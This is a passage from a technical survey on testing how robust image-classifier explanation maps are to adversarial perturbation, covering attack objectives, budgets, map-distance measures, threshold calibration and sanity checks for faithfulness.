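|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct label | 62.8% | 0.028 | 10.4% | 0.215 |
| Towards a random wrong label | 0.9% | 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.345 |
| Towards the most probable wrong label | 0.0% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.339 |

An undefended network seems to withstand most explanation-preserving attacks that use the first objective, but it withstands none that use the third, even with the same budget. The third objective also keeps the maps closer to the originals.

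The reason is the size of the gradient after the label has changed. For plain cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the correct label's logit has size $1-P_y$, which rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as $P_y$ drops from 0.5 to 0.01. The attack therefore pushes hardest on the label after it has already changed. An attack aimed at a wrong label $t$ minimises $-\log P_t$, whose derivative with respect to $t$'s logit has size $1-P_t$. This falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as $P_t$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the remaining steps can go toward changing the map.

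Hahnemann and colleagues say that plain cross-entropy outweighs the explanation loss, and that no choice of settings gave satisfactory results. In the explanation-preserving attack, the tuning seems to have overcorrected, putting so much weight on the map that most labels did not change.

Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence that the problem was the objective, not the double goal. They perturbed ImageNet photographs to produce randomly chosen wrong labels while trying to preserve the saliency map or the class activation map. The attack produced the chosen label every time on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169.

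### Signs of a weak attack

If more steps or restarts still produce more failures, the attack has not converged, and the result overstates robustness. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) includes a typical check, comparing PGD with 100 and 1,000 steps and with several restarts. Robust accuracy dropped only marginally. However, an attack with a zero gradient will also give the same result after 1,000 steps, so the researcher should also confirm that the explanation loss has a nonzero gradient and improves during the run.

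*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that restarts are particularly useful on networks trained for robustness. They need care when the output is random, because a classifier that sometimes errs by chance will eventually err if the attack is repeated often enough. A SmoothGrad map with fresh noise may cross the threshold τ in the same way. Repeated runs on the clean image again provide the baseline.

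Running an attack with a very large budget is another way to check that it works. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives all these grey images one label, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is 40%, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Explanation maps have no equally simple limit, because the label has to stay the same. But a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the worst-case change in the map cannot shrink as ε grows. If the measured change shrinks, the attack has missed the worst case at the larger budget.

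If noise or FGSM finds a failure that PGD missed, PGD has not found the worst case. An attack with a stricter goal also should not succeed more often than one with a looser goal, but this happened in Hahnemann and colleagues' results. On networks trained with PGD, robust accuracy was 45.5% under the prediction-only attack but 35.0% under the explanation-preserving attack, which had to change the label while preserving the map. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 35.0%. One possible reason the prediction-only attack succeeded less often is that they used the improved objective only for attacks that involve the map.

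Attack settings that work on one network may also be wrong for another. Dombrowski and colleagues used 1,500 steps against gradient maps on VGG-16 but 4,000 on AlexNet. If a researcher tunes an attack on an undefended network and reuses the settings on a defended one, the defended network may seem more robust only because the settings don't suit it. Hahnemann and colleagues avoided this by running a new 100-trial search for settings for each defended network and each type of attack.

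### Budget and cost

A test of joint robustness must use the same budget for attacks on the label and attacks on the map, and for every network in a comparison. The researcher should set this budget before seeing any results. Its unit also matters, because many programs rescale pixel values before passing them to the network. If a program divides the values by a standard deviation of 0.25, a limit of 0.031 on the rescaled values allows a change of only 0.0078 (2/255) in the original values, instead of 0.031 (8/255).

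Testing at a single perturbation budget can hide differences between networks. If every explanation map fails at 8/255, the test cannot rank the networks, even though some maps might have withstood 2/255. Running the attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 shows how the robustness of the label, the map and both together changes with the budget.

Attacks on maps take a lot of computation because each step has to compute the map and then differentiate it. Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images once with 500 steps takes five million such computations. For SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies, it takes 250 million. Hahnemann and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole study would take about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics processors, most of it for retuning the attacks on 435 trained networks.

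A researcher with limited computing power can save time without weakening the test. One successful attack on an image rules out joint robustness for that image, so the faster attacks can run first and the 500-step attacks only on images that withstand them. Tuning can use a random subset of the images, but reducing the number of attack steps weakens the test.

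## Measuring how far two maps differ

An attack on an explanation map succeeds if the distance $D$ between the clean and perturbed maps exceeds the threshold τ. About ten measures of $D$ are in use, and they disagree often enough that the choice of measure can change the outcome of a test.

### Comparing the values

Let $a$ be the clean map and $b$ the perturbed map, each with $n$ values. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences:

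$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$$

The error, averaged over all cells, is zero for identical maps. Because it uses the raw differences, both maps need the same normalisation. It also depends on how much of each map is empty. Suppose two maps each have four cells with the value 1, in different places, and zeros everywhere else. The error is 8/25 = 0.32 for 5 × 5 maps but only 8/2,500 = 0.0032 for 50 × 50 maps, although the highlighted cells do not overlap in either case.

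Cosine similarity removes the overall brightness of each map:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two maps equals 1 if one map is a positive multiple of the other. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, prefer this measure because they think a comparison should depend on a map's direction and not on its magnitude. It can be misleading when all the values are positive. For example, the maps (3, 2, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 2, 3) highlight opposite cells, yet their cosine similarity is 24/26, or about 0.92.

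Pearson's correlation subtracts each map's mean first:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

For the same two maps it is −1. It ignores overall brightness and any constant added to a whole map.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two maps within small windows and averages the results. For one window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

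where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The constants prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. A window that is empty in both maps scores 1. If 90% of the windows are empty in both and the others score 0, the average is 0.90. A sparse map can therefore look stable on SSIM even if everything it highlights has changed.

### Comparing order and overlap

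Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks of the values. Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of pixels. If the two maps put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, it equals

$$\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A value of 0.17 means that the maps agree on the order of about 58% of all pairs.

Neither rank correlation measures the size of the differences, and both give unimportant pixels as much weight as important ones. In a 224 × 224 map, the top 1,000 pixels are 2% of the total. If a perturbation left these unchanged and shuffled the ranks of the other 49,176, Kendall's correlation would be only about 0.04.

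Top-k overlap has the opposite weakness. Let $S$ be the set of the $k$ most important pixels in the clean map and $T$ the same set for the perturbed map. The overlap is $|S\cap T|/k$, which ignores every pixel outside the two sets and the order within them. Intersection over union (IoU) divides by the combined area instead:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

If two sets have the same size and a top-k overlap of $t$, their IoU is $t/(2-t)$, so it adds no information beyond $t$. IoU is useful when the regions differ in size, for instance when each contains all the cells above half of its map's maximum.

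An attack cannot follow the gradient of a rank correlation or a top-k overlap, because these measures change only in jumps. Wang and Kong call Kendall's correlation the most common index for evaluating maps, and they consider cosine similarity its most suitable differentiable substitute. An attack that maximises the difference between maps under one measure may not find the worst case under another, so a researcher who reports top-k overlap should also try an attack that targets the top pixels directly.

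### A bright block that moves

A small example shows how the measures behave when a highlighted region moves. The clean map has a bright 2 × 2 block in its upper left corner, and in the perturbed map the block has moved one pixel to the right:

$$a=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

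The two blocks share two cells. Top-4 overlap is therefore 2/4 and IoU is 2/6. Four cells have changed by 1, so the squared error is 4/25. The table adds three other changes for comparison:

| Measure | One pixel right | Two pixels right | Opposite corner | Same place, half as bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
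| Pearson | 0.40 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 1 |
| Top-4 overlap | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IoU of the top 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SSIM, whole map as one window | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| Top-4 overlap, one-pixel shift allowed | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

With the usual correction for ties, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations equal Pearson's here, because the maps have only two different values.

Every measure except the last compares each cell only with the cell at the same position. Once the blocks no longer overlap, the distance between them has no effect, so a shift of two pixels gets the same score as a jump to the opposite corner. A user would probably consider the explanation unchanged after a shift of one or two pixels, at least on a large image, but not after a jump to the opposite corner.

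### Allowing for small shifts

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes explanations look more fragile than they are. Under top-k overlap, they report, random noise can appear to be as strong an attack as a deliberate one. Their remedy is to count a pixel as matched if it lies close to an important pixel in the other map. Let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. They then compute two shares:

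$$\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k}$$

The left quantity, called precision, is the share of the clean map's top pixels that have a top pixel of the perturbed map nearby. The right quantity, recall, is the share of the perturbed map's top pixels that have a top pixel of the clean map nearby. With $w=1$, both equal 1 when the block in the example moves one pixel.

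Before computing a rank correlation, they replace each value in a map with the average over its neighbourhood. In the example, averaging over 3 × 3 cells raises Spearman's correlation from 0.40 to 0.82. They also prove that this averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so smoothing cannot make a map look less stable on that measure.

On one photograph of a flower, an attack on the top pixels of Integrated Gradients reduced top-1000 overlap to 0.14, while precision was 0.37 with a one-pixel tolerance and 0.62 with a two-pixel tolerance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images of digits and clothes, average overlap was near 40% but precision with a one-pixel tolerance was above 90%, so most of the attack's apparent effect on these datasets came from top pixels shifting by only one pixel.

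Kamath and colleagues found that the top pixels of Integrated Gradients sometimes crowd into one small part of the object. They therefore also tried selecting the top pixels one at a time, each time excluding the pixels around the last choice. For random sign noise on ImageNet and an ordinary ResNet50, the scores were:

| Map | Top-k overlap | Three-pixel tolerance | Tolerance and spread-out pixels |
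|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The plain gradient is the most stable of the three in the first two columns and the least stable in the last.

The objection to top-k overlap is sound, but these higher scores need to be compared with the scores expected by chance. A tolerance of three pixels lets each pixel match any of 49 positions. For two unrelated sets of 1,000 random pixels in a 224 × 224 image, this raises the expected score from 2% to about 62%. For 100 random pixels in a 28 × 28 MNIST image, a one-pixel tolerance raises it from 13% to 68%. Real maps form clumps, so their chance level will differ, but a score of 0.71 may be much closer to chance than it appears. Spreading the pixels out also changes the explanation, because the user would see a different set of pixels.

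Kamath and colleagues tested whether people share their view by showing participants a flower image with two maps, one for the original and one for a perturbed copy. They report that 70.37% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 29.63% with top-k overlap. However, they counted an answer for top-k overlap only if the participant preferred the original's map. They counted participants who found the maps different but both relevant, or who preferred the perturbed copy's map, as agreeing with the tolerant measure. The survey is therefore better evidence about whether perturbed maps still look plausible than about whether people see them as unchanged.

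The attacks behind these scores also targeted other objectives, such as the strict top-k overlap. When Kamath and colleagues changed an attack to target the tolerant measure, it became weaker on both measures, to their surprise. The maps may be hard to move over larger distances, or nobody may have found a good way to search for such moves yet. Until somebody does, high scores on the tolerant measure are a loose upper bound on stability.

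The tolerance should be set in image pixels, because a one-cell tolerance in a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map would allow a shift of 32 image pixels, perhaps from a dog's head to its shoulder.

### Dividing by the change in the input or output

A map that changes a lot after a tiny perturbation is less stable than one that changes as much after a large perturbation. Some measures therefore divide by the size of the perturbation. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, start from the oldest of these ratios:

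$$\max_{x'}\frac{\|M(x)-M(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The maximum is over nearby inputs with the same predicted label. Agarwal and colleagues raise the same objection as Kiourti and colleagues, that a good explanation should change if the network treats the two inputs differently. In a small two-layer network, they found perturbed inputs that kept their label although their internal representations resembled those of the other class. They propose to divide by the change in the network's behaviour instead. Relative Output Stability (ROS) uses the logits $h$:

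$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable map. Relative Representation Stability has the same numerator but divides by the relative change in a hidden layer, and Relative Input Stability divides by the relative change in the input.

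The max function from the earlier example shows a problem with such ratios. Between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), its gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of length 1.41, while the input changes by only 0.0141, so the older ratio is 100. Between (1.0000, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1.0000), the gradient changes by the same amount, but the ratio is 10,000. In a ReLU network the ratio has no upper limit near a kink, so it may depend mainly on how close together the sampled inputs are. ROS fails on this example for other reasons. The output does not change, so the arbitrary constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ becomes the denominator, and the second pixel's gradient is zero at the clean input, so its relative change is undefined.

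The least important pixels can dominate ROS even when their values are not zero, because a small absolute change can be a large relative one. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.011 contributes a relative change of 10, while one that drops from 1 to 0.5 contributes 0.5. ROS needs a different numerator for Grad-CAM maps, which contain many exact zeros.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the ratios on three tables of personal data, with 100 test points and 50 random perturbations of each point. SmoothGrad's explanations were the most stable on the representation and output ratios. Fifty perturbations may have been too few to find the true maximum of each ratio.

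### How measures disagree on real maps

Hahnemann and colleagues compared twenty Grad-CAM maps with the same target picture, a square. Four of them show how the order can depend on the measure:

| Map | Mean squared error | Pearson | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Map A is closer to the square than map B by squared error and Pearson's correlation, but B is closer by SSIM. The same reversal occurs between C and D. Across all twenty maps, Pearson's correlation falls almost steadily as squared error rises, so these two measures give similar rankings here. SSIM rankings differ from theirs more often. Hahnemann and colleagues recommend using a combination of measures.

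The choice of measure can also affect how large an improvement appears. Wang and Kong report a top-k overlap of 0.47 and a Kendall correlation of 0.17 for Integrated Gradients on a normally trained network under attack. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the input raised the overlap to 0.53 and more than doubled the correlation, to 0.38.

Bhusal and colleagues got conflicting results from two measures of saliency map stability. After adversarial training, the maps had a higher SSIM under random noise, which suggests that they had become more stable. But ROS also rose, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that they had become less stable. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between stability relative to the input and stability relative to the output.

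Part of the conflict may come from the formulas. Adversarial training also made the maps sparser, concentrating importance in fewer pixels. More near-empty windows would raise SSIM, and more near-zero values in the clean map would raise ROS. ROS would also double if training halved the change in the logits without altering the relative change in the map. To separate these effects, researchers should report the numerator and denominator of ROS as well as the ratio.

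### Averages over a test set

A distance describes one pair of maps. Hahnemann and colleagues use five summaries for a whole test set, all based on squared error in their main results:

| Summary | What it averages |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | distance between the maps of the clean and the attacked input, in one network |
| Forgeability | distance between the attacked input's map and the attacker's target picture |
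| Fooling rate | share of images whose distance to the target is below a threshold |
| Fidelity | distance between the clean input's maps in the original and the defended network |
| Deviation | distance between the clean input's map in the original network and the attacked input's map in the defended one |

A robust network has low vulnerability but high forgeability, because low forgeability means the attacker got close to the target. With a correlation instead of squared error, a robust network has high vulnerability and low forgeability. "Fidelity" here is the distance between two networks' maps and does not measure whether either map is correct.

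Forgeability and vulnerability can give very different impressions of the same network. On undefended networks, a prediction-preserving attack with the square as its target produced an average forgeability of 0.012 and a fooling rate of 99.8%, and moved the maps by 0.163 on average. Without a target, the attack moved them by 0.329, about twice as far. Vulnerability measured under a targeted attack can therefore greatly understate the worst case.

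### Comparing each map with an object mask

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, studied how explanations change under attack, using 189 ImageNet photographs and EfficientNetV2B0, a pretrained convolutional network. For each photograph, they made a mask of the object with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images. They then measured how well the top 15% of pixels in each explanation map matched the mask before and after two prediction-only attacks, FGSM and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which resembles PGD without a random start. They did not compare the clean map directly with the attacked one.

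| | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.94% | 58.73% | 45.50% |
| IoU with mask, Grad-CAM | 34.66% | 33.67% | 32.75% |
| IoU with mask, SmoothGrad | 19.83% | 19.63% | 19.46% |
| IoU with mask, LIME | 24.78% | 24.57% | 24.63% |
| Root mean squared error, Grad-CAM | 37.40% | 37.95% | 38.43% |

The network's accuracy fell by almost half under BIM, while the average IoU changed by less than two percentage points for every method. Nur and Sadat suggest that the measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the attack, so the small change in IoU is not enough to conclude that the explanations were robust.

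Much of this insensitivity comes from comparing each map with a mask instead of with the other map. For example, a dog might cover 40 pixels of a 10 × 10 image, and each map might highlight 15 of them, all on the head in the clean image and all on the hind legs in the attacked image. Both maps would have an IoU of 15/40 = 0.375 with the mask, but the IoU between them would be zero.

The published averages put only loose limits on how far the clean and attacked maps differ. Root mean squared error obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two maps can be as small as the difference between their distances to the mask or as large as the sum. For Grad-CAM under BIM, the average error between clean and attacked maps could be anywhere from about 1% to 76%. 1 − IoU also obeys the triangle inequality, so the average IoU between the two maps could be anywhere from 0 to 0.98.

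Averaging can hide changes too, since a map that moves onto the object in one image cancels a map that moves off it in another. The fixed 15% also limits the score. If the object covers 40% of the image, no map can have an IoU above 0.375. BIM changed the network's predicted label for at least 84 of the 189 images, so many of the attacked maps explained a different prediction.

SmoothGrad also ranked best on one measure and worst on the other, with the lowest error against the masks and the lowest IoU. Agreement with an object mask is a reasonable measure of whether a map covers the object, but it doesn't measure stability. For that, Nur and Sadat would have had to compare the clean and attacked maps directly, on the images that kept their label.

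### Calibrating the scale

A squared error of 0.05 or a correlation of 0.6 means little without reference points. The researcher can compute three using the same network, map method and measure.

The lower end is the distance between repeated runs on one clean image, which matters for methods with a random component, like SmoothGrad and LIME. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explanation method 50 times on each of 50 inputs and examined how each feature's score varied. If two features' scores overlap widely across runs, their order is unreliable. They report the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ features can be reliably ordered despite this variation.

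For normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, their measure of separation between two features is

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where Δ is the difference between the average scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Features that differ by 2σ have a separation of 0.81, where 1 would mean no overlap. Conti and colleagues worked with tables that have few features. In an image, the pixels ranked 1,000 and 1,001 usually have nearly the same score, so some of the change in top-1000 overlap can come from the cut-off alone.

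The comparison also included a control that assigns importance at random. In one dataset, this control was at least as stable as DiCE, one of the real methods, on 96% of the inputs. Without the control, a reader could have mistaken DiCE's results for slight but real stability.

The next reference point is how much the map changes under random noise within the attack's budget. The distance between maps of unrelated images then shows how large a complete change would be. That distance is rarely the theoretical maximum. Photographers tend to put objects in the centre, so two unrelated Grad-CAM maps may overlap a good deal. Pairs of images with the same predicted label make a stricter comparison than pairs from different classes, because their maps may have more in common.

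Suppose repeated runs differ by 0.01 on average, noise moves the maps by 0.03, an attack moves them by 0.12, and maps of unrelated images differ by 0.15. The attack has covered

$$\frac{0.12-0.01}{0.15-0.01}\approx0.79$$

of the distance from sampling error to an unrelated map. If unrelated maps differed by 0.60 instead, the same attack would have covered only 19%. The score can exceed 1, because an attacker can aim for the opposite of the clean map. On Hahnemann and colleagues' undefended networks, the prediction-preserving attack without a target reduced the average Pearson correlation to −0.47, whereas two maps with no relation to each other would have a correlation near zero.

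Comparing maps from unrelated images also helps identify a network whose maps hardly depend on the image. If an attack changes its maps by only 0.001, but maps of different images also differ by only 0.001, the small change is not evidence that its explanations are robust.

### Choosing the threshold

People can help decide which distance counts as a change. To set the threshold for their fooling rate, Hahnemann and colleagues asked seven annotators to judge whether each of a sample of maps was close to the target picture. The maps came from an undefended network and a defended one, to cover a wide range of distances. The majority vote decided each map's label. They then tried every threshold from 0.02 to 0.20 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one that maximised

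$$\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\mathrm{TNR}}$$

where TPR is the share of "close" maps that fall below the threshold and TNR is the share of the other maps that do not. A threshold with shares of 0.90 and 0.80 scores 0.85, and one with 0.98 and 0.60 scores 0.77, so the formula favours thresholds that work for both groups.

| Target picture | Threshold (squared error) | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.084 | 0.73 |
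| Right half | 0.141 | 0.70 |
| Left half | 0.132 | 0.45 |

Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among several annotators beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If the annotators use both answers equally often, a kappa of 0.73 means two of them agree on about 86% of the maps, and 0.45 means about 72%. Agreement is only moderate for the left half, which makes that threshold less certain, although Hahnemann and colleagues describe agreement as high for all three pictures.

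The thresholds also differ by a factor of up to 1.7 between target pictures, so a value found for one cannot simply be used for another. The value 0.084 cannot be used as τ in a test of explanation robustness, because it separates maps that resemble a square from maps that do not. τ has to separate perturbed maps that still give the same explanation as the clean map from those that give a different one. The same procedure would work for finding τ if the annotators saw pairs of clean and perturbed maps and judged whether both highlighted the same evidence.

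Without annotators, the calibration distances can limit the choice of τ. A τ below the 95th percentile of the distances between repeated runs would count sampling error as failure. A τ above the typical distance between unrelated images would let almost any change pass. The choice between these limits is partly a judgement, so it helps to plot each network's share of failed maps over the whole range. The ranking of two networks depends on τ only if their curves cross, which a single failure rate would not show.

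## Checking that a stable map still explains the prediction

Suppose a network produces the same explanation map for every image. No perturbation can change the map, so its vulnerability is zero and it passes any threshold τ. But a user who sees the same map for a ship and a dog learns nothing about either prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues note that earlier work on defences largely overlooked this problem.

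Other stability scores also don't test whether the map explains the prediction. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index, 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the map under small, non-adversarial changes. A constant map gets the highest possible score, 1. They intend the index to complement measures of faithfulness.

Adding a faithfulness score to a stability score can still favour a stable map that does not explain the prediction. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) combines the two scores as a weighted sum. With equal weights, a constant map that scores 1 for stability and 0 for faithfulness gets 0.5, while a map that scores 0.45 on both gets 0.45. On some overfitted models, one explanation method gives every feature zero importance. The framework adds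 a tiny constant to each value before normalising, so these blank maps all become the same uniform map and get a perfect stability score. Requiring a minimum score on each measure is safer.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting explanations can fit the same behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust an unstable map, but stability isn't enough to make a map faithful, since a constant map is stable regardless of how the network makes its predictions.

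### How training can reward a constant map

A natural way to stabilise maps is to add a penalty for changes in the map to the training loss. Hahnemann and colleagues adapted one such method, robust attribution regularisation (RAR), to Grad-CAM:

$$L=-\log P_y(x')+\lambda\,D\big(M(x),M(x')\big)$$

The first term rewards a correct label on the attacked image $x'$, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two maps agree, whatever they look like.

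A network can satisfy both terms with constant maps. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. For every ship, the first map is 3 in all four cells and the second is 0. For every truck, the first is 0 and the second is 3. The network can classify perfectly from these values, but the class activation map for the predicted label is 3 in every cell for both ships and trucks. This map correctly describes the last layer but does not show which part of the image mattered.

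No defence in the experiments produced strictly constant maps. With every defence, attacks that preserved the prediction and had no target picture still moved the maps by at least 0.013 on average.

### Comparing the defended network with the original

To detect maps that have become stable but useless, Hahnemann and colleagues use fidelity and deviation, the two measures that compare the defended network with the original. If $M_0$ is the original network's map and $M_1$ the defended network's, they are

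$$\mathrm{Fidelity}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(M_0(x),M_1(x))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Deviation}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(M_0(x),M_1(x'))\big].$$

Lower values are better for both. If a map is constant, the attack has no effect, so the two values are equal. They are above zero unless the original maps were also constant.

A defended network that returns the same map for every image provides a baseline for fidelity. With squared error, the constant map closest to the original maps is their average, and its fidelity is half the average distance between the original maps of two unrelated images. If that average distance is 0.20, the baseline is 0.10. A defence that scores no better than this has kept nothing specific to the individual image.

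The measures distinguish between real defences. CRC penalises differences between the maps of clean images and randomly perturbed copies, without reference to the original maps. Its fidelity was 0.108, and the correlation between its clean maps and the original ones was only 0.34. Standard adversarial training, which has no term for maps, had a fidelity of 0.044 and a correlation of 0.73. CRC trained for 200 passes through the data and adversarial training for only 10, but ATEX, another defence that trained for 200 passes, had a fidelity of 0.050, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain CRC's result.

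Deviation can be lower than fidelity. Under untargeted prediction-preserving attacks, the adversarially trained network had a deviation of 0.038, and its attacked maps were closer to the original maps than its clean maps were. A likely reason is that these attacks push the network towards the correct label. Its accuracy rose from 76% on clean images to 96% under attack, so it agreed more often with the original network, which was 92% accurate.

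Both measures assume that the original maps should be preserved. Hahnemann and colleagues used those maps as the reference for simplicity, because human annotations are rarely available and researchers disagree about whether a correct explanation exists. But if adversarial training teaches a network to use different evidence, a faithful map has to change, and fidelity penalizes that change. The networks also have accuracies of 92% and 76%, so they must give different labels to at least 16% of the images.

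### Randomising the weights or the labels

An explanation map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test this by destroying the learned weights:

1. Compute the map for an image on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
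4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A method fails if its maps hardly change. Guided Backpropagation failed on every network and dataset, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation's failure matters for robustness because it also had the lowest adversarial sensitivity in the ResNet34 comparison described earlier. A map that depends mainly on the image, and little on the weights, will be stable when the image barely changes.

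The result can depend on the measure of similarity. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradients are random. Grad-CAM has a similar problem with SSIM. On Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, its SSIM with the original maps stayed among the highest of the methods tested, as did Guided Backpropagation's, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing.

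An untrained network with random weights can produce a convincing map. For a network with one convolutional layer, Adebayo and colleagues show that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs are on in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The same ReLUs are on throughout a uniform region and different ones are on at edges, so the map traces the outlines of objects.

In their other test, the researcher trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. If this network's maps resemble those of the network trained on the correct labels, the explanation method does not depend on the relationship between images and labels.

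Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that drew random maps would also pass. Failing them doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful, because the result of the weight test can depend on the data, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. The paper used images containing several objects, and trained one network to name a digit and another to name a shape in the same images, so only one object determined each network's label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In tasks like this, we know what the map should highlight, which we usually don't know for photographs. However, a method that succeeds on these tasks may still fail on a network trained on photographs.

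### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a map is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should quickly lower the class score. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) used two common versions of this test in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* Deletion replaces the 448 highest-ranked pixels with grey, records the class probability, and continues with the next 448 until the whole image is grey. The result is the area under the probability curve, and a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a grey image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. A map fails if it does no better than removing or adding pixels in random order.

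Deletion and insertion scores are unsuitable for comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks because they depend heavily on confidence. On images that both classified correctly, ResNet-50 gave an average probability of 0.89 after ordinary training and 0.56 after adversarial training. If deletion lowered both probabilities to zero in a straight line, the areas under the curves would be 0.445 and 0.28. The adversarially trained network would look much better, even though deletion removed the evidence equally fast in both. Across ten networks, Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between average confidence and average deletion score. Adversarially trained networks always scored better on deletion, and ordinary ones on insertion. Dividing each curve by its starting probability would remove the difference in this example. Each network also needs its own random-order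 control.

Grey patches cause another problem, because the network was not trained on images with holes. One remedy is to retrain it on images with the highlighted pixels removed, but then the shape of the holes can reveal the class. For example, if the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map highlights the object, so removing those pixels leaves a hole whose position gives the retrained network the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A network given only the outlines of the removed areas reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

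The alternative, ROAD, makes missing pixels harder to detect by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours and then adding a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the resulting equations for all the missing pixels together.

How the removed pixels were filled in changed which maps looked best. With a fixed filling value, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight map methods, with a correlation of 0.01. With ROAD, the correlation was 0.58. ROAD also requires no retraining, so evaluating one method took Rong and colleagues 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

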